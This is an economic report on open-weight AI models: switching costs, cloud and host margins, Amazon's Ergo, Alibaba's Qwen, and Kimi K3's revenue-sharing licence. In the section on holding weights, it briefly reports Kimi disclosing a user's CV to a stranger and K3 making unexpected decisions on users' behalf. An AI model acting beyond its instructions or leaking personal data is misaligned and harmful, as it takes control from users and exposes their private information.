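Changing models also takes work. Vercel's *Open weight models for teams routing production traffic off frontier APIs* points out that a developer can switch by editing one line of code, but then has to test everything that depends on the model. Instructions written for one model often work worse on another. Models also differ in the format they use to call other software, for example to look up an insurance policy. If the application expects a different format, it may treat the call as ordinary text and report no error. An insurer could then get a fluent summary of a claim from a model that never received the policy. Closed services usually filter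 harmful content, so a company that leaves one may have to add its own filter.

Whether this work pays off depends on how much the company spends on tokens. Suppose the work costs $45,000 in engineers' time and cuts that spending by three quarters. A company that spends $20,000 a month saves $15,000 and recovers the cost in three months. A company that spends $2,000 a month needs 30 months, and by then it will probably want to change models again.

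Most of these costs come from changing the model, so they matter less to a company that already rents an open-weight model and wants to run it itself. The company can download the same weights and keep its instructions, but it must set up the software that interprets the model's requests, which the host used to handle.

Routers make it easier to change models. Among Vercel customers that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July 2026, three in five changed at least a quarter of their model mix between the two months. A company can also send copies of real requests to a new model and check the answers before any user sees them.

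Taboga notes that banks and hospitals need a supplier that documents how it handles data, submits to audits and accepts liability. A host can agree to these terms for an open-weight model, but Nagle and Yue warn that small hosts may give customers less legal protection than an established developer. A host also usually can't document the training data. A bank that runs its own copy has no supplier to hold responsible for the model's mistakes.

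Many customers want a finished product, such as a coding assistant that already works with their files and permissions. A host that sells only tokens doesn't provide this. But the product's maker can build it on an open-weight model, so customers can get both good integration and cheap tokens.

Renting also gives customers quick access to new models. In July 2026, 81% of the tokens on Vercel's router went through models that it had not offered six months earlier. Constellation Research cites Vercel data showing that teams with more than 10 million requests a month regularly used an average of 35 models. Few companies could keep that many running on their own servers, but a router can offer them all, including open-weight ones.

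Only the developer and the clouds it authorises can offer the newest closed models. Most businesses seem to use these models sparingly. In Ramp's data, Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best model, accounted for 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending there. The rest went to Anthropic's other models, so access to the best model explains only a small part of why these customers stayed with a closed developer.

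### Reasons to hold the weights

Holding the weights gives a company more control over its data, because it can run the model on machines with no connection to the outside world. A host has to receive the customer's text, though an American host of Kimi K3 can at least keep that text from Moonshot. Nagle and Yue met organisations that feared foreign agents could intercept their questions even when a foreign model ran locally. Nagle and Yue call this a misunderstanding.

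Sending text to Moonshot's own service would be riskier. Taboga mentions a case in which Kimi disclosed a user's CV to a stranger, and Chinese law can require companies to cooperate with state intelligence. US companies that buy open models seem comfortable with Chinese ones, which received 89% of their spending in Menlo Ventures' survey. Moonshot acknowledges that K3 can make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, and using a local host doesn't change that.

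Some people need their own copy of the weights. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a small model stored on the phone. They often have no signal, so they couldn't rely on a hosted model. Mozilla also describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. No company was likely to rent out such a model, because the language has almost no commercial market.

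Holding the weights protects a customer from having a model withdrawn. A customer who rents a closed model can lose it at short notice. Nolan reports that the US government briefly suspended foreign access to Claude Fable 5 on national security grounds. A host can also drop an open-weight model. The customer can then look for another host, but may not find one if the model is old and few people still use it.

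An insurer that rents Kimi K3 can also store a copy of the weights in case every host drops the model. Storing the 1.56 terabytes would cost about $31 a month, at two cents per gigabyte. If the hosts did drop K3, the insurer could rent accelerators and run the model itself. It would need to find the machines and people who know how to set them up, so a company that can't tolerate a few days' interruption has to arrange both in advance.

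A company that runs its own copy can also decide when anything about the model or its setup changes. A host might start storing the weights in fewer bits to save money, which could alter some answers. That matters to a hospital that has spent months testing one version.

Hosts already offer a good deal of customisation. Fireworks says that more than 95% of its traffic comes from models specialised on customers' own data, according to Constellation Research. Menlo Ventures found that only 10% of AI developers trained models further in 2026, up from 6% the year before, and that 91% of those developers relied on an outside partner. Both findings can be true because a few developers with heavy traffic could account for most of what Fireworks handles.

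A company with its own copy of the weights can compress the model to fit machines it already has, or use it to train a smaller one, without waiting for a host to support the method. It can also keep the resulting model, which a host's contract may not allow.

**Bargaining power.** Armilla's *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models* calls open weights an "exit right" because a customer who can leave is in a better position to negotiate. Suppose an insurer pays $1 million a year for a closed model. A host would supply a suitable open-weight model for $300,000 a year, but switching would cost $400,000. Leaving would therefore cost $700,000 in the first year, and would save money that year only if the closed developer charged more than that. If the insurer has already tested the alternative and only $100,000 of work remains, the first-year cost of leaving falls to $400,000.

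The insurer can make this threat without holding the weights, as long as a hosted model would work as an alternative. Customers of hosted models can also threaten to change hosts. In 2025, Nagle and Yue found 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Anthropic, Amazon and Google all offered Claude Sonnet 4, but at the same price. A company's own copy adds to its bargaining power mainly if it can run the model for less than hosts charge. Even then, a small customer that pays the published price may be unable to negotiate.

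### Companies that have switched

Several companies have moved work from closed models to open-weight ones. In August 2026 Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and business information, introduced Thomson-1, a document-review model built from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. It had previously used Claude for this work. Its technology chief, Joel Hron, said that specialising a strong open model can produce capable AI at lower cost.

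Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, used to customise closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It has now trained Kimi K3 further to make Harvey Tenet. Harvey says Tenet does better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks, though it has a commercial interest in that claim. Both companies work in a narrow field where they know what a good answer looks like, which makes customisation more worthwhile.

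Other companies have switched to open models without doing all the work themselves. The coding company Cursor built on a Chinese open model and used Fireworks' machines to run it during training. Taboga reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

Companies have less reason to announce a move in the other direction, so the evidence for it comes from surveys. heise online's *Changing of the guard* cites Menlo Ventures' finding that open models' share of enterprise use fell from 19% at the end of 2024 to 13% in mid-2025. Menlo Ventures (2025) wrote at the time that slower progress at Western open-model developers had held back adoption, and that spending was consolidating around a few closed models. Some companies may have left open models, but the share would also have fallen if new work had gone to closed ones.

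By September 2026, Menlo Ventures' figure was back at 19%, up from 11% a year earlier. In between, Chinese developers had released much stronger open-weight models. Meta's Llama, the most popular open model in 2025, received only 7% of US companies' spending on open models in the 2026 survey, while Moonshot's Kimi received 61%. Those customers became more willing to use open-weight models once better ones were available, even though switching still took work and the new models came from China.

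## How do cloud providers make money from free models?

A cloud company that sells access to a free model pays for the machines that run it but usually pays the developer nothing. The same is true of every other host, so the model itself brings in little profit once hosts start to undercut each other. Large clouds have an advantage because they own machines and because customers who come for the model often buy other services too.

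### Where $100 goes

Suppose the insurer spends $100 on tokens from an open-weight model and another $100 on tokens from a closed one. The table shows where the money goes, using invented figures. It assumes that both models cost the same to run per token, but that the closed model's tokens are priced three times as high. The insurer's $100 buys three times as many tokens from the open model, so the machines do three times as much work. In the middle column, a specialist host such as Fireworks sells the tokens but rents its machines from the cloud provider.

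| | Open model, sold by the cloud | Open model, sold by a specialist host | Closed model, sold by the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer receives | $0 | $0 | $65 |
| Specialist host keeps | – | $15 | – |
| Cloud spends on machines | $60 | $60 | $20 |
| Cloud keeps | $40 | $25 | $15 |

The cloud keeps more of each $100 a customer spends on an open model than on a closed one. But an insurer with a fixed number of letters would spend only $33 on the open model for work that costs $100 on the closed one. The cloud would keep about $13 of that, slightly less than the $15 it makes from the closed model. It earns more from the open model only if cheaper tokens lead the insurer to use at least 12.5% more of them. If competition then cuts the open model's price by a fifth, the cloud keeps less than $7 for the same work, and the insurer would have to use 2.25 times as many tokens for the cloud to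 make $15 again.

The table also leaves out what the closed developer does with its $65. A developer that spent 55% of its revenue on computing, as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026, would spend about $36 of the $65 that way. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS made an operating profit of $17.8 billion on sales of $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of 39%. If the developer spent all $36 with the same cloud, the cloud would make another $14 at that margin, for a total of $29. The $29 is an upper limit, because Anthropic also buys computing from Google and Microsoft. With a free model, the developer gets no money from the sale to spend on the cloud's machines.

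A licence can also change the first two columns. Moonshot, for example, wants a share of what large hosts earn from Kimi K3.

### Selling tokens and renting machines

AWS sells tokens mainly through Bedrock, which processed nearly 17 times as many tokens in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much on the service. If other customers' spending grew at the same rate, the average price per token fell by about 60%. Open models could explain some of that fall, since Amazon had just added Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Bedrock. Cheaper closed models or more use of cached input could also explain it.

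Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that Bedrock could become as big as EC2, AWS's core service for renting ordinary computers. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that running models already brings in "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue.

When a cloud provider rents out machines by the hour, the customer pays for idle time. Open-weight models bring providers more of this business because customers can install them on rented servers, which they can't do with closed models such as Claude.

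Rent can be much higher than cost. SemiAnalysis estimates that the largest clouds spend about $18 an hour to own and run eight B300 accelerators, so AWS's list price of $142.42 an hour would leave it about $124. Customers with long reservations usually pay less than the list price, and machines earn nothing while they are unrented.

A cloud can also profit from sales it loses to a specialist host, if the host rents its machines from that cloud. This works best for clouds that own their data centres or lease them for many years. Jassy said using a neocloud's capacity instead lowers a cloud's operating margin by about 35 percentage points. A cloud that keeps $40 of every $100 of revenue on its own machines would keep $5 on a neocloud's.

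### Designing chips in-house

A cloud provider that buys accelerators from Nvidia pays for Nvidia's profit as well as the cost of making the chips. Amazon and Alibaba avoid part of that expense by designing some of their own chips. They still pay a manufacturer, and they need to use enough of the chips to recover the cost of designing them.

Suppose in-house chips cut the cloud's spending on machines in the first column from $60 to $40. If competition then cuts the price of those tokens from $100 to $65, a cloud that uses Nvidia's chips keeps $5 and a cloud with its own chips keeps $25. Rivals can download the same weights, but they would also need cheaper machines to match that margin.

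Amazon's Trainium accelerators and Graviton processors also saved customers more than $2 billion in the third quarter, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on Amazon's earnings call. Customers' commitments to buy capacity on the two chips had grown more than twentyfold in a year. Trainium is currently available only through AWS, but Amazon intends to offer it elsewhere at the end of 2027.

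Open-weight models help cloud providers keep such chips in use. Engineers have to adapt a model before it runs well on a new type of accelerator. If the weights are public, the provider's own engineers can do this without waiting for the model's developer.

Alibaba's chip business, T-Head, had shipped 470,000 AI chips by February 2026, according to National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*. More than 60% of them served outside customers through Alibaba Cloud. Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) reports more than 650 outside customers for T-Head's Zhenwu processors.

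### Selling storage, databases and security

If the insurer already keeps its claims files on AWS, it can run Kimi K3 on Bedrock without sending the files to another company or getting a new supplier approved. An AI agent that checks a claim may also search a database, open old letters and keep a log of what it did, all of which AWS can charge for.

Jassy described this to investors as a flywheel, in which companies put their applications and data in AWS and run models close to that data. They then buy more computing, storage and networking to train models further and to run the tools their agents need. A year earlier, Alibaba's managers had said that wider use of AI was raising demand for computing, storage and other traditional cloud services, according to VectorShift's *2026 q2 summary*.

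These extra sales allow a cloud to charge less for tokens. Suppose the insurer buys $100 of tokens and, as a result, $50 of storage and database services. If the cloud makes AWS's average margin of 39% on those services, it earns about $20 more. It could then cut the price of the tokens to $80 and still make as much as it would from selling the tokens alone for $100. A specialist host that pays $85 in rent, as in the table, would lose money at that price.

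As with the chipmaker's extra accelerators, only sales that would not have happened otherwise count here. Growth in AWS's total sales doesn't show how many of these there were, because companies are also moving ordinary work to the cloud. Jassy estimated that about 85% of the world's IT spending still goes to systems on companies' own premises.

### Filling multi-year spending commitments

Large customers often commit to spending a minimum amount with a cloud provider over several years in return for a discount. At the end of September 2026, AWS had $578 billion of contracted work that it had not yet delivered, at least twice as much as a year earlier.

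Suppose the insurer has agreed to spend $3 million on AWS over three years. With six months left, it still has to spend $400,000. If Bedrock purchases count toward that commitment, the insurer can buy tokens there with money it already owes AWS. Buying the same tokens from Together AI would be an extra expense, even if Together AI charged less.

AWS doesn't gain anything immediately, since the insurer owes the $400,000 either way and AWS now has to run the machines. It gains when the contract ends, because a customer that has used everything it paid for is more likely to sign again and may commit to spending more.

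Free models probably account for a small part of the $578 billion. Anthropic has committed to spend $100 billion on AWS capacity (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models*). Alibaba also benefits from customers' commitments, as an increase in advance payments for cloud services partly offset its infrastructure spending in the September quarter (陈, 2026, *阿里最新财报*).

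### Bargaining with closed developers

A free model can increase a cloud's profits even if few customers use it. In the closed-model column of the table, $80 remains after the cloud has paid for the machines, and the cloud and the developer have to agree on how to divide it. In a standard economic model of bargaining, each side gets what it could make without a deal, and the two split the rest equally. If the cloud could make *a* without a deal and the developer could make *d*, the cloud gets

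*a* + (80 − *a* − *d*) / 2.

Suppose that without a deal, the developer could make $50 by selling to the same customers directly or through another cloud, while the cloud would make nothing. The cloud then gets $15 and the developer $65, as in the table. If the cloud could instead make $10 by moving some of these customers to an open-weight model, its share of the closed model's sales would rise to $20, and the developer's would fall to $60. This would happen even if no customer switched, as long as the developer believed enough of them would.

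Amazon has some reason to want more suppliers, because each developer can demand less when Bedrock offers more models that can do the same work. Jassy expects that within two or three years, six to eight models will each be able to handle at least 95% of workloads. Cloud firms have also argued publicly for open weights. Xu and colleagues cite a July 2026 letter in which a coalition that included some of these firms wrote that open weights strengthen competition and help customers avoid lock-in.

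But Amazon also owns part of Anthropic and announced in 2026 that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, so pushing down these developers' share would reduce the value of its own investments. Whether free models have changed the terms of either company's deal with Amazon is guesswork.

### Amazon's Ergo

On 1 December 2026, Amazon released the weights of Ergo, a model for software engineering and long office tasks. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each token. Customers can download it from Hugging Face or rent it on Bedrock for $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*).

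Ergo's licence is free. It lets companies run, modify and redistribute the model and build it into commercial products, subject to an acceptable-use policy (Gillin, 2026, *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*). Other hosts can therefore probably sell Ergo without paying Amazon.

Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's work on AI models and chips, said that customers had asked for such a model. They wanted to move work to open-weight models, but for most of that work they had only a few to choose from, mainly from Chinese companies. Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* that these customers worried about security, new regulations and whether supply would continue.

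This explains why customers want an American model whose weights they can hold, but not how Amazon benefits from giving them one. Amazon could have kept Ergo private and been its only seller.

One likely answer is that Amazon loses little when someone runs Ergo elsewhere, and can still make the most attractive offer itself. On Bedrock, Ergo runs on Amazon's Trainium3 chips and produces more than 400 tokens a second. A "Turbo" version reaches 2,200 on Trainium3SR, a new system that Amazon designed together with the model. A 1,500-token reply takes under four seconds on the standard service and 0.7 seconds on Turbo. A competing host can download Ergo but can't buy Trainium3SR. Amazon has opened Turbo only to a limited group of customers and hasn't announced its price. If it charges extra for the speed, it will make money more from the chip than from the model.

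Customers who run Ergo themselves also have to test it and protect their own data. Some will prefer to pay AWS to handle more of this work. Because Amazon made Ergo, the company doesn't owe another developer a share of Bedrock's sales.

Ergo is good enough to compete with other open-weight models but not with the most expensive closed ones. The table shows some of the results Amazon (2026) published at launch. Higher scores are better.

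| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's own software tasks) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own very long tasks) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 |

Ergo beats Kimi K3.1 Pro on the tests that Amazon built from its own work, but not on the two public ones. Amazon kept the data for its tests out of Ergo's training, so Ergo can't have memorised the answers, but it may still suit Amazon's kind of work better than other companies'. Claude Opus 5.5 is far ahead of Ergo on Amazon's tests, and DeSantis acknowledged that Ergo was "not quite as good" as the newest closed models. Customers with the hardest work therefore still have a reason to buy Claude on Bedrock.

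Customers also save less with Ergo than its low token price suggests. On AI SWE, Ergo cost an average of $1.41 per task, compared with $1.58 for K3.1 Pro. The original Kimi K3 costs three times as much as Ergo per input token and five times as much per output token. If K3.1 Pro's prices are similar to K3's, Ergo must have used many more tokens per task or saved less through caching.

DeSantis said Ergo's price "isn't a promotion". That suggests the price covers the cost of running the model, but Amazon hasn't published that cost. The price on the model's fourth day also can't show how much customers will use it.

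Amazon could recover the cost of developing Ergo from a small fraction of its cloud sales. If Ergo cost $300 million to develop and AWS keeps $40 of every $100 in sales, as in the first table, AWS would need to sell $750 million of Ergo's tokens to break even. That is 0.4% of AWS's current annual sales rate of $184 billion, but it might exceed a start-up's entire revenue.

### Alibaba's Qwen

Alibaba has followed this strategy longer than Amazon, and has recently become less open. In August 2026 it released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, then its best model, under a licence that restricts commercial use, and it also sold access to the model. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*, gives the overseas price as $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Chinese customers paid about 15% less.

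On 16 November Alibaba introduced a successor, Qwen4-Max, without releasing its weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) lists prices of $1.50 and $4.50. Alibaba therefore charges a quarter less for this model, which nobody else can sell, than for its open-weight predecessor. In Alibaba's own test of office work, the average cost per task fell from $4.43 to $1.67. If Alibaba calculated both costs at these prices, Qwen4-Max must have used about half as many tokens per task, since the token price fell by only a quarter.

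Location may help explain why Alibaba has become more cautious while Amazon is becoming more open. In the second section's example, a chipmaker gained from publishing a model only if it made a large share of the extra chip sales. The same applies to cloud providers. Alibaba cites a 38.1% share of China's AI cloud market in 2025, the largest of any company. A Chinese company that uses Qwen may well run it on Alibaba Cloud, but an American company is more likely to run it on AWS or with a specialist host. In that case, Alibaba pays for the training while others sell the tokens.

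TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) reported in August that Alibaba planned to take a share of revenue from large commercial users of its next Qwen model.

Alibaba reports its cloud and its model laboratories separately, so its accounts show more than most companies' accounts do about who pays for free models. The September figures come from 饶 (2026), *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. Profit here means adjusted EBITA, which excludes interest, tax and some other costs.

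| Billions of yuan | June quarter 2026 | September quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and chip sales | 48.4 | 61.0 |
| of which AI-related products | 12.4 | 17.9 |
| Cloud and chip profit | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| Model laboratories and applications: sales | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Model laboratories and applications: profit | −13.9 | −10.5 |
| Combined profit | −8.2 | −1.7 |

The cloud's profit did not cover the losses on models and applications in either quarter, though it came much closer in the second. These losses include more than the cost of giving Qwen away, because the same division runs the Qwen app, which gets more expensive as people use it more. 饶 reports that Alibaba blamed the app's running costs for part of the loss. Some of the cloud's customers would also have used it without Qwen.

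Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that stronger models make the company's other cloud services "more attractive and compelling". If he is right, the model and cloud divisions should be judged by their combined results, which still showed a loss in September.

Wu aims for more than $100 billion a year in sales to outside cloud customers by 2030, with a 20% margin. The cloud business's margin was 14.5% in the September quarter. He expects spending on AI machines to pay for itself within three years, but new export controls on computing have made supply less certain. In September, Alibaba (2026) set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032, but two months later Wu said the company might lower its long-term plans for computing capacity.

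### Competition between hosts

Hosts with spare machines can undercut each other until the price of a model barely covers the cost of running it. When Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, most hosts charged as much as Moonshot did, so prices had not fallen this far. A host with the same costs as in Kummer's test would have kept about 78% of the price of one of the insurer's letters, before paying for staff and idle time. At 25% utilisation, it would have kept about 14%.

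Several things can keep prices above cost. Machines were scarce, and Jassy said in October that customers were taking new AWS capacity almost as fast as the company could install it. A host with no spare machines gains nothing by cutting its price. Customers may also pay more for faster replies or for a supplier their security team has already approved. A licence that gives the developer a share of sales raises every host's costs.

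Different models also compete with each other. The next table compares the cost of the insurer's usual letter (4,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens) at the sellers' published prices.

| Model | Seller | Weights | Cost per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo | AWS | Open | 0.85 cents |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba, overseas | Closed | 1.28 cents |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba, overseas | Open | 1.70 cents |
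| Kimi K3 | Moonshot and most hosts at release | Open | 3.45 cents |

Amazon's price for Ergo leaves other hosts little room for profit. If Ergo cost as much to run as K3 did in Kummer's test, a letter would cost a host 0.74 cents on a full server, and a host that charged Amazon's price would lose money below about 87% utilisation. Ergo is probably cheaper to run, since it has fewer than half as many weights as K3, but a host that rents its machines would still find it hard to undercut a cloud that makes its own chips.

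Specialist hosts can survive if they run models more efficiently than the cloud does. In the first table, the specialist pays the cloud $85 for machines that cost the cloud $60. If the specialist's software produces twice as many tokens per machine as the cloud's, it needs half as many machines and its rent falls to $42.50. It can then charge less than the $60 the cloud would spend to do the same work. The cloud can improve its software too, and both can use good open-source programs such as vLLM.

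A specialist can also sell something other hosts don't have, such as the customised models that make up most of Fireworks' traffic. A customer can't look up another host's price for a model that only it uses, and moving the model takes work even if the contract allows it.

### What the clouds' accounts show

Amazon reports AWS as a single segment, so the published AWS profit combines free models with Claude, ordinary computers and everything else AWS sells. Alibaba's figure for AI-related products doesn't separate Qwen from other AI services either. Lambert hasn't seen any of the big clouds report free models separately.

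Selling computing has been profitable while open-weight models have been spreading. AWS's sales grew by 39% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and its operating margin rose from about 35% to 39%. Profit at Alibaba's cloud and chip business more than doubled over the same period. Google Cloud, which designs its own accelerators and sells them to others, grew even faster, by 103% according to a figure linked in Millward's report.

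None of this shows that free models made the clouds more profitable. AWS may earn most of its AI profit from closed developers, which rent its machines and sell through Bedrock. It may also offer some open models at a loss to attract customers for other services. The claim that clouds profit from free models is based on the gap between hosts' prices and their estimated costs, and on what managers have told investors.

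Operating profit also spreads the cost of machines over several years, while the cloud provider has to pay for them upfront. Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion of cash in the year to September 2026, but its spending on equipment left a shortfall of $42.4 billion. It plans to spend about $220 billion in 2026, mostly on AI data centres, and more in 2027. Alphabet spent more than $51 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter alone (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Alphabet's share price fell sharply after it reported the results.

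Today's margins therefore depend partly on how long the machines stay useful. If a cloud provider spreads the cost of a $600,000 server over five years, it subtracts $120,000 from its profit each year. If newer chips make the server uncompetitive after two years, the true cost was $300,000 a year, and the provider made much less from its free models than its accounts showed at the time.

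## Can developers claim a share of what hosts earn?

A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache, lets anyone run a model, change it and sell access to it. DeepSeek V4 Pro has an MIT licence, so a host that earned $50 million a year from it would owe DeepSeek nothing. A developer that wants a share has to put a condition in its licence and have a model that hosts would rather pay for than replace. Moonshot is trying this with Kimi K3. Amazon now sells the model and reportedly shares the revenue, though the percentage isn't public.

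### How software companies tried to charge clouds

Several software companies had the same problem years earlier. They gave their programs away and hoped to earn money by running them for customers, but cloud providers could run the same programs and already had the customers. Three of the software companies responded by changing their licences.

| Program | Licence change | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
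| MongoDB, a database | October 2018 | AWS launched DocumentDB, its own database that accepts many of the same commands |
| Elasticsearch, a search engine | January 2021 | AWS copied the last freely licensed version and developed it as OpenSearch |
| Redis, a fast data store | March 2024 | AWS, Google, Oracle and others backed Valkey, a copy of the last freely licensed version |

MongoDB wrote a new licence, the Server Side Public License, which Elastic and Redis later adopted as one of their options. The licence requires a company that sells the program as a service to publish the code of almost everything it uses to run that service, including backup and monitoring software. Large clouds were unlikely to do that, so in practice they had to make a deal with the developer or stop selling new versions.

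Alibaba Cloud signed a deal with MongoDB in 2019, and Microsoft kept selling Redis under an agreement. AWS mostly built substitutes instead. OpenSearch and Valkey are forks, separate projects that start from a copy of existing code. The forks were legal because the new licences applied only to later versions. Elastic in 2024 and Redis in 2025 added the option of a standard open-source licence, but by then the forks had their own users. MongoDB kept its restrictive licence and did well by selling its own cloud service.

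Hosts can't fork Kimi as easily as Redis, because programmers can improve a copy of Redis a little at a time, while building a much better model takes another expensive round of training. Bedrock has offered Kimi K2.5 since February 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026). AWS could keep selling that model on the older terms, but it couldn't turn it into K3 with patches. It could instead sell another developer's model, much as it responded to MongoDB by offering its own database.

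### Meta's agreements with Llama hosts

Meta put a similar condition in the Llama 2 licence in July 2023. A company needed Meta's permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out, and Meta could refuse or set a price. Later Llama licences kept this rule. Meta counted users only at release, so a company that passed the threshold afterwards could keep using that version for free.

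The clause doesn't mention cloud providers, but Zuckerberg told investors later that month that Meta had them in mind. If a company like Microsoft, Amazon or Google was going to resell Llama, he said, "we think we should get some portion of the revenue". He added that Meta had started making such deals but that he didn't expect them to bring in much money soon.

Meta received a percentage of what some hosts earned from Llama, according to a court filing unredacted in March 2025. The filing, by lawyers for authors who accused Meta of training Llama on pirated books (*Kadrey v. Meta*), didn't identify the hosts. The payments were probably small, since Meta expected no meaningful revenue from generative AI in 2025 or 2026.

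Specialist hosts like Together AI and Fireworks had far fewer than Meta's threshold of 700 million users, so they could sell Llama without asking Meta. Moonshot set its own threshold low enough to include them.

### What the Kimi K3 licence requires

When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, it asked large companies only to display the name "Kimi K2" in their products. The clause, which Willison quotes, applied to any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. K3's licence keeps this rule, with the new model's name, and also requires a company that runs a "Model as a Service" business to have a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months.

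Moonshot AI defines such a business as one that lets others use a language model, or train one further, with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. The definition excludes finished products that use the model only within particular features, and services that pass requests to a model on someone else's machines. A company of any size can use the model internally for free, as long as outsiders don't get access to the model or its outputs. The table applies these rules to some companies from earlier examples.

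| Company | Does it need an agreement? |
|---|---|
| AWS, selling K3 tokens on Bedrock | Yes |
| A host whose whole group takes in $5 million a year | No |
| A router that only passes requests to hosts | No |
| The insurer, summarising letters for its own staff | No |
| The maker of the insurer's claims application | Probably not, if users can reach K3 only through the application's features |
| A cloud that rents the insurer machines for its own copy | Apparently not |

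Harvey, which trained K3 further to make a model for lawyers, probably falls under the exclusion for finished products too. It might still have to display "Kimi K3" if its product brought in more than $20 million a month.

The $20 million threshold counts all the revenue of a company and its affiliates, so a large company can't avoid the rule by hosting K3 in a small subsidiary. AWS takes in $20 million in about an hour. The blog Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud that resells models is already above it. A company that needs an agreement needs it for any commercial use of K3, so Amazon would need one even to build K3 into a shopping assistant.

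But the licence doesn't seem to cover the rent that clouds earn on machines running K3. HKU SPACE's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS* describes two ways an organisation can install the model on Amazon's machines. If the insurer did this for its own staff, it would be the one using the model. AWS would only be supplying machines, so it could charge for every hour without owing Moonshot anything.

### What Moonshot asked for and what it got

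The licence doesn't set a price. Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's revenue from K3 services, according to *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon*, a Reuters story published by the Jerusalem Post on 26 August 2026. Three people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that the talks were at an early stage and might fail. One said the companies still disagreed about how to split the revenue, what data Moonshot could have and how to audit the number of tokens sold.

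Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller clouds, according to the same sources. Chinasoft, a Chinese IT services company, had announced a revenue-sharing deal in July without disclosing the split.

More than ten hosts were selling K3 by then, according to Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, an article by the technology news service of Tencent, which publishes competing models. Many of these hosts run K3 on their own machines. DigitalOcean, for example, chose the hardware, tuned the software and checked the results against Moonshot's benchmarks. Together AI announced a partnership that also covers Moonshot's future open-weight models.

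Wallstreetcn finds it odd that most hosts charged about as much as Moonshot, since their costs differ, but reports no evidence that Moonshot sets their prices. A revenue share alone can't explain such high prices. At Kummer's costs, a host with a full server could pay Moonshot 30% of its revenue and still break even at $4.30 per million output tokens, far below Moonshot's $15.

On 21 September, two Chinese outlets reported that Amazon had added K3 to Bedrock and that the revenue-sharing arrangement had taken effect. TMTPost's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* calls it the first time a Chinese developer has supplied the big three clouds on such terms, and says Alibaba Cloud has a similar deal. The other report, *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (吕, 2026), has much of the same wording, so the two probably had the same source. Neither gives a percentage, and both say Moonshot is still working on deals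 with several foreign clouds.

Microsoft can also offer Kimi through another host. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported that Microsoft's customers got access to K3 in July on Foundry, its platform for AI models, with Fireworks running the model. Microsoft may not need its own agreement with Moonshot, because the licence exempts services that pass requests to another host and anyone who uses K3 through a host that Moonshot has certified. Any share for Moonshot would then have to come from Fireworks.

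Moonshot released its next model, K3.1 Pro, in October at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than K3 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). It published the weights in November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) mentions no change to the licence. Microsoft sells the new model through Fireworks for $2.05 and $10.35, slightly more than Moonshot charges (Microsoft, 2026). If Moonshot gets a fixed percentage of such sales, it earns a third less per token than it did from K3.

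### What a 30% share would cost a host

A 30% share of sales can take most of a host's profit. The table uses the invented costs from the previous section.

| Illustrative figures, per $100 of sales | Cloud with its own machines | Specialist host that rents machines |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of machines | $60 | $85 |
| Host keeps, with no revenue share | $40 | $15 |
| Developer's 30% share | $30 | $30 |
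| Host keeps, after paying the share | $10 | −$15 |

The cloud gives up three quarters of its margin, and the specialist loses money on every sale. To pass the cost on to customers and keep $40 again, the cloud would have to raise its price from $100 to about $143. It would lose money at any price below about $86, while a host with the same running costs selling a permissively licensed model could charge as little as $60 without a loss.

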